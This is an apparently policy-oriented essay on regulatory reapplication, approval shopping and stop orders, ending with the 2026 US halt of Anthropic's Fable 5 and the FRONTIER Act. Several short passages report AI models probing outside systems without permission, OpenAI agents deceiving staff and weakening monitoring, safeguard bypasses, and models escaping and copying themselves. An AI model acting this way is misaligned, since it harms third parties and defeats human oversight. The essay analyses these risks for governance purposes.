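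In 2007 the patent office tried to limit each applicant to two continuations and one round of continued examination. Anyone who wanted more would have had to explain why they could not have presented the new material earlier. A court blocked the rule the day before it was to take effect, and a panel of the Federal Circuit later held that the limit on continuations conflicted with the patent statute. The office withdrew the rule in 2009. A legislature that wants to limit reapplications should therefore write the limit into the licensing law, because an agency may not have the power to add one.

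### Ethics boards

Applicants can shop for approval most easily when several bodies can each grant it and don't know about one another's refusals. American researchers who want to test drugs on people need approval from an ethics board (an institutional review board). Hospitals and universities run some of these boards, and others are independent businesses. In 1998 the inspector general of the health department reported hearing of "a few situations" in which researchers unhappy with one board had switched to another without telling the new board.

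FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), published in March, asked for comments on making researchers disclose earlier reviews. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) explains why the agency dropped the idea four years later. Most of the 55 comments came from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping for a favorable board and didn't think it was a significant problem. Many worried that tracking reviews would create more work, especially for studies at several hospitals, and that boards would wait for one another. The federal office that protects research subjects also saw no sign that shopping was common. The FDA concluded that it either didn't happen or wasn't serious enough to justify a rule.

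The workload was a fair concern, but the comments were poor evidence that shopping was rare. A board normally has no way of finding out that another board has already refused a study, which was the problem the rule was meant to solve. The FDA could have learned more by asking a sample of boards for their refusals and checking whether the same studies went ahead elsewhere.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, later ran a small test in which its staff invented a company and a surgical gel, and sent a plan for a risky trial to three independent boards. In 2009 the office reported that two had rejected the plan and one had approved it. The test showed that a researcher could get a rejected plan approved by trying several boards, though one invented study can't show how often real researchers do this. A one-page form listing earlier refusals and the reasons for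 them would have taken honest researchers little time, and would not have required boards to wait for one another.

### Choosing the assessing country

Pesticide companies seeking EU approval for a new active ingredient can choose which national authority writes the first assessment, even before any authority has refused them. The EU's food safety agency and the other countries then review the assessment, and the EU makes the final decision, so a lenient assessor can influence the result but can't approve the chemical alone.

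The choice matters more for the finished products that farmers buy. The EU groups its countries into three zones for evaluating these products. A company proposes one country in a zone to evaluate its product, and other countries there can refuse to accept the resulting approval only on limited grounds. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice made refusal somewhat easier, holding that a country need not follow the evaluation if it has more reliable scientific data showing an unacceptable risk.

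Companies have innocent reasons to prefer one country as assessor, such as shorter queues or more experience with a type of chemical. But the European Parliament noted concerns in 2019 that the choice was opaque and could create conflicts of interest. It also wanted a different country to assess each renewal, so that no authority would check its own earlier work. If the EU assigned the assessor, companies couldn't shop for a favourable one, and honest companies would lose only some convenience.

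### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in a 2016 article, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one example, scientists have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air, and any of them can publish the details without the others' consent. They all want to do good but estimate the consequences differently. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic scientist decides for everyone, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. The larger the group, the more likely someone is to publish when they shouldn't.

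Regulators are in the same position if a product approved in one country reaches all the others. Suppose five countries each approve 5% of unsafe products and refuse 20% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Unsafe products released | Safe products blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 23% | 0.03% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| All five must approve | Almost none | 67% |

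Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give more weight to the rest of the group's views, for example by deferring to a majority. As with judges on a panel, a majority rule keeps both kinds of error low. But the countries' mistakes won't be fully independent, and governments rarely let others vote on their licences. Under a more modest agreement, each country would report its refusals, and any country that approved a product another had refused would have to respond to the reasons for the refusal.

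Published model weights cross borders, whereas a weedkiller approved in Portugal doesn't contaminate wells in Finland. A developer refused in one country could therefore release its weights through a subsidiary in another. Limits on reapplying to a single agency do little to prevent this unless other countries at least check for earlier refusals.

### What each limit costs an honest applicant

Disclosing past refusals takes little effort, but the next panel may then count an unlucky refusal against a safe product. This is partly justified, because 35% of second applications in the first table are unsafe, compared with 10% of original ones. A panel should therefore require stronger evidence the second time. But it should read the reasons for the earlier refusal, because a refusal for missing paperwork is weak evidence that a product is dangerous.

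If an agency requires new evidence before a company can apply again, a wrongly refused company must pay for another study. That is fair if the first application had real gaps. If the application was already good enough, the company should instead have an appeal that can send the flawed refusal back to the agency.

Companies can also run several trials and submit only the best result. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial, it has a 12% chance of passing at least one of five. An AI developer could similarly repeat a safety test until the model passes. A reapplication should therefore report every relevant test since the refusal, including the failures.

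Some zoning laws make applicants wait before reapplying. In Massachusetts, a board that has refused a special permit can't approve the same request for two years unless a large majority of its members finds "specific and material changes" in the conditions behind the refusal. Applicants can't avoid the wait by withdrawing at the last minute, because they need the board's permission to withdraw after public notice of the hearing. The exception for material changes makes the rule bearable for honest builders. Without such an exception, a long wait could destroy the value of a safe product, and two years would amount to a permanent ban for an AI model.

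Fees discourage only companies that expect to fail and would gain little from success. The patent office charges large applicants $1,500 for a first round of continued examination and $2,860 for each later one, which is little compared with what a valuable invention is worth. As with appeals, a fee high enough to deter a company seeking a very valuable licence would shut out most small companies. The agency could reduce this harm by refunding the fee after an approval, but small companies would still have to pay it upfront.

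The law could raise the standard of proof with each application. It could allow the first panel a 2.5% chance of approving an unsafe product and halve that chance for each later panel, so that the total never exceeds 5%. With the same bell curves, the first panel would refuse 30% of safe products and the second 40%. About 12% of safe products would fail twice, compared with 4% if both panels kept the original standard. Officials can't measure their error rates this precisely, but they can ask for an independent replication at the second attempt and a different kind of test at the third.

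For irreversible approvals, the best combination is to require new evidence and a new panel. The first panel would list what the company has to fix and later decide only whether the new application addresses that list. If it does, the new panel would review the earlier refusal and all the test results, then decide the whole application. If the first panel is stubborn, this affects only its narrow decision, and the company can't get a new panel by submitting the same case again.

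The agency would also have to decide when a changed product counts as a new one. AI developers update their models often, so an application history tied to a model's name would soon be lost. If a panel refused a model because it helped testers plan a cyberattack, the developer should also have to address that finding when it applies for its next model, even if the name has changed.

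## Stopping a technology already in use: frontier AI in 2026

Limits on reapplying don't affect American AI developers, because they can release new models without asking permission. Officials who think a model is dangerous have to make the company stop. A *stop order* is a government order halting something that was already approved or didn't need approval. The EPA's suspension of heptachlor and the FDA's ban on ephedra were both stop orders.

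Stop orders differ from licensing mainly in that the product stays in use unless officials act. Delay therefore leaves dangerous products in use, whereas in a licensing system it causes false denials. The agency also has to discover the danger itself, because no applicant has had to investigate it.

In return, safe products reach people without delay. The value of this approach depends on how early the regulator orders a harmful product stopped. Take the earlier two-year example, where the product brings a benefit of 10 a year and a possible loss of 1,000. Suppose the regulator allows the product at once and stops it when harm appears, instead of waiting a year for a perfect test. The table shows the largest loss that can occur before the product is stopped without making waiting the better choice.

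| Chance that the product is unsafe | Largest tolerable loss before the order |
|---|---|
| 1% | 990 |
| 5% | 190 |
| 10% | 90 |

At a 1% risk, even a very late order is good enough. At 5%, an order that comes after a loss of 100 is good enough only if officials reliably issue it. If they issue it only half the time and otherwise let the full loss happen, the average loss is 550, and the regulator should have waited.

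### Makena

Makena shows how long a stop order can take when the company has a right to contest it first. Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women, about 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on a placebo. In February 2011 the FDA gave it accelerated approval, on condition that a second trial confirm it helped the babies.

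The second trial, of about 1,700 women, found no benefit. About 11% of women in both groups gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier. The company announced this in March 2019, but the drug stayed on sale for another four years.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Company announces the failed trial | March 2019 | – |
| Outside advisers vote 9–7 for withdrawal | October 2019 | 8 |
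| The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | October 2020 | 11 |
| The FDA grants the company a hearing | August 2021 | 10 |
| Hearing, after which advisers vote 14–1 for withdrawal | October 2022 | 14 |
| The FDA withdraws approval | April 2023 | 6 |

The hearing lasted three days. Preparing for the next step took up nearly all of the 49 months, and the company had little reason to hurry because it could sell the drug throughout. In March 2023 it offered to withdraw Makena but wanted time to wind down. The FDA refused and ended the approval at once.

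The early approval also weakened the evidence for withdrawal. Few American women would risk getting a placebo once they could get Makena from a doctor, so most participants in the follow-up trial came from Russia and Ukraine. The company then argued that the result might not apply to American women, who had a higher risk of premature birth. A regulator who allows a product on condition of later research should therefore ask whether people will still take part once the product is on sale.

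The harm from this delay was small compared with a catastrophe. Women had painful injections and faced some risk of side effects for no proven benefit, and the advisers' first vote was close partly because no other drug was approved for the purpose. Congress still shortened the process in December 2022. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and a company facing withdrawal gets a meeting and a written appeal instead of a full hearing.

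American drug law also lets the health secretary stop a drug much faster, before any hearing, if it poses an "imminent hazard". The best-known use of this power was in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. An ineffective drug like Makena isn't an imminent hazard, so Makena went through the slow procedure.

### Anthropic's models in June 2026

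The US government's first stop order against a leading AI model took effect within hours. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which the director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in that section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

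On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5. Less than three months earlier, the company had shared Mythos, a model of the same class, with only a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology.

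At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or the new Mythos 5. This applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. The letter was legally a licence requirement, but in practice it halted a product already in use.

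On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted all the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

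OpenAI's next model went through a milder version of the same process, though the government issued no order. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, but didn't publish it.

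### Reasons for the order and objections to it

The administration was concerned that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse such models. According to Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the dealings had damaged trust.

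Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger. The company said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. It had reviewed a demonstration of what it believed was the bypass, and said this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. If Anthropic was right, the order prevented little harm, because hackers could use another model instead. But hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, by the company's account, so a mistaken order would harm many users.

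Outsiders couldn't check who was right, because the government didn't publish the order, its evidence or the conditions for lifting it. The government lifted the controls in exchange for promises that were mostly about future cooperation. The danger may have fallen during those 18 days, or the two sides may just have repaired their relationship. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick's explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which fits either account.

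The secrecy also made it hard to rule out that the government was acting on a grudge. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were in litigation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that this led some people to suspect the government was targeting the company. It suggests that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, how to remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness.

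The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. For years, the department had also said in published opinions that using software over the internet isn't an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

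The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, but no statute sets the rules. The argument is partly persuasive because, although OpenAI formally agreed to delay GPT-5.6, refusing would have been risky when officials had just forced a rival's best model off the market. But this informal system lacks the main advantage of a licence, because a developer that never contacts the government can release a model by default.

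Both critics accept that the government needs some power of this kind. The think tank wants Congress to create a temporary power, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for such a process is in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the bill that would also create private verifiers. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text by the U.S. House of Representatives lays down this procedure:

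1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
2. The Secretary issues a *provisional order*, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary also has to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
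4. While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary can replace it with a *final order*, which needs a written finding and lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.
6. The developer can challenge a final order in one court, the federal district court in Washington, and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

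Keeping a model off the market for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. The model therefore returns to the market automatically unless the Secretary keeps making the case against it, and the developer doesn't have to prove it safe.

The bill is less clear about how much danger the Secretary must show. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving help with weapons that isn't publicly available, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escaping control. It is unclear whether a 1% chance of disaster is "material". "Imminent" is also ambiguous, because the bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally,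 this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster might be years away, but a judge could easily read it more narrowly.

The hearing gives the developer less protection than it seems to, because the Secretary can choose the hearing officer and makes the final determination. The first independent review is in court, and the court defers to the Secretary. Filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend the order, which makes sense when the order exists to prevent a catastrophe. Sending every case to one court also prevents developers from choosing a favorable court, as R.J. Reynolds did over its e-cigarettes.

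Under the bill, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law is unconstitutional. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end before a judge looked at the evidence for it. The developer would get that evidence for its hearing, and Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. The public might not see the order, because the Secretary has to publish only final orders.

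Section 8 limits repeat applications by developers and repeat orders by the Secretary. A developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary can reject a later application without considering it fully unless it rests substantially on new facts. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

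The limit on the Secretary could put a model back in use despite strong evidence against it. A final order is possible only while a provisional order is in force, and only after the Secretary has decided any hearing the developer asked for. If the hearing officer falls ill and the 45 days run out, the model returns to use and the Secretary can't start again on the same evidence. Congress could fix this by letting the court extend a provisional order for a few weeks when the government has a good reason for missing the deadline.

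The bill handles changed products well. An order normally covers later versions made by altering the model, as well as new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer can't avoid the order by renaming the model. But the power applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the Under Secretary for AI Security can raise by regulation but not lower. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models below that threshold, Congress would have to change the law before officials could use section 8 against those models.

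Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is aimed at improvised measures like the June letter, but it might not have stopped that letter. The government could argue that it was controlling exports to foreign spies, and Anthropic could reply that the alleged danger was a cyberattack, which the bill covers.

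### Nobody else can ask for an order

If the Secretary stops a model, its developer gets a hearing, a court case and an appeal, but section 8 gives nobody a right to contest a refusal to stop a dangerous model. Mowshowitz criticised the same one-way appeal in the 2024 bill, where it applied at an earlier stage.

The closest thing to an outside trigger is the verifiers' duty to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the referral is for "consideration", and section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to act on it or even reply. A hospital whose software the model could break into has no formal way to ask for an order.

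General law would be little help. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in executions, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law unless the statute gives them a standard to apply. The DDT challengers had such a standard in the "substantial question" rule, but the FRONTIER Act provides only that the Secretary "may" issue an order.

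Letting anyone sue for an emergency order would invite developers to target their rivals' models. A narrower right to sue would avoid most of this. If a verifier refers a danger to the Secretary, the law could require the Secretary to issue an order or explain the refusal in writing, in either case within a week. An official challenger with access to the evidence could then ask a court to review the explanation. The court could return an inadequate explanation to the Secretary with a short deadline, without having to decide whether the model was dangerous.

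States might also act. In September, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on AI developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but it would leave in place general laws that don't single out AI developers. A state could still go to court under such a law if the Secretary did nothing.

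### Rival bills and the next Congress

Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. That earlier draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House sent H.R. 9925 to its committees on energy and commerce and on science, where it was pending in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It had not become law by early November.

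*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a confidential rival draft that Anthropic circulated to a few congressional offices and Politico obtained. It used similar thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. But the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and the model would stay available until a judge agreed.

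Whether an order takes effect before or after independent review matters more than the risk thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer loses some weeks of business to a wrong order before anyone independent reviews it. Under Anthropic's draft, the public carries the risk until the court rules. A judge can act within a day in an emergency, but only if the government can explain a highly technical danger to someone who has never seen the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would reconsider the risk thresholds and revise the language on state laws.

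The Center for American Progress calls the AI Kill Switch Act another early attempt to deal with these problems. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what form AI legislation would then take. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

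The fastest way to stop a model is for its developer to do it. The developer knows more about the model than any agency and needs no hearing to switch it off, but it can switch it back on just as freely. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. On 29 September the leading companies signed an accord with President Trump that committed them to internal controls and outside auditors. Cooperation between rivals also carries legal risk. Four subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming they broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

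### The European Union's powers

EU law already allows regulators to take AI models off the market. The AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

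The European process is designed more for negotiation than for emergencies. Before requiring a measure, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding. In June, Anthropic got its models back in a similar way, but the European conditions would rest on a statute and a formal decision that a court could review.

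Outsiders are also somewhat better placed than under the American bill. An independent scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain that its developer has broken the rules. Neither can force the Commission to act, but an official who ignores a written alert from the government's own experts will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the danger.

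The Commission can withdraw a model from the market, but it may have no power over accidents before release, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Lau and colleagues report that in September, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, and some of this happened during testing. The FRONTIER Act avoids this gap by covering development and internal use.

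An EU order would also leave the model available in the rest of the world, where someone could still use it to attack a European hospital. The American order in June reached every user because it applied to the developer in its home country. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called that power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

### Harms that come before the order

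Even a perfect procedure can't undo what happened before officials used it. How much they can still prevent depends mostly on where the model is running.

| Situation | What a stop order can still prevent |
|---|---|
| People misuse a model through the developer's own service | Nearly all further misuse, within hours |
| A user has already learned how to make a weapon | Further help from the model, but not use of what the user learned |
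| The developer has published the weights | New versions and support, but not use of existing copies |
| Someone has stolen the weights, or the model has copied itself elsewhere | Use by the developer, but not by the thief or the escaped copy |

The Fable order came three days after release and worked completely, because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, the order would have come too late. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't change that, because an order under it binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, which doesn't include a stranger running a copy.

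Misuse may also be heaviest at the start, because criminals who expect to lose access have a reason to hurry and their targets will fix the flaws in their software over time. Suppose officials need 30 days to discover a danger and issue an order. The order prevents 92% of the harm if that harm would have been spread evenly over a year, but only about 12% if half of the remaining harm happens every ten days.

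Some dangers are hard to notice. In October OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring while doing internal coding work. In such a case only the developer can report the problem, and it may find out late because its monitoring failed. Rules that require developers to report such incidents help only after someone inside the company has noticed them.

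Advance notice would make stop orders more useful without requiring a licence for every model. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a risk report before or when it releases a new model or the weights of an existing one, so the Secretary might first read the report on the day the weights are released. A rule requiring the report 30 days earlier would give officials time to test the model and issue an order. But if the officials were overworked or their tests were inconclusive, the developer would still release the weights on the thirtieth day. Where that is unacceptable, the law has to require a licence, so that the developer cannot release the weights without approval.
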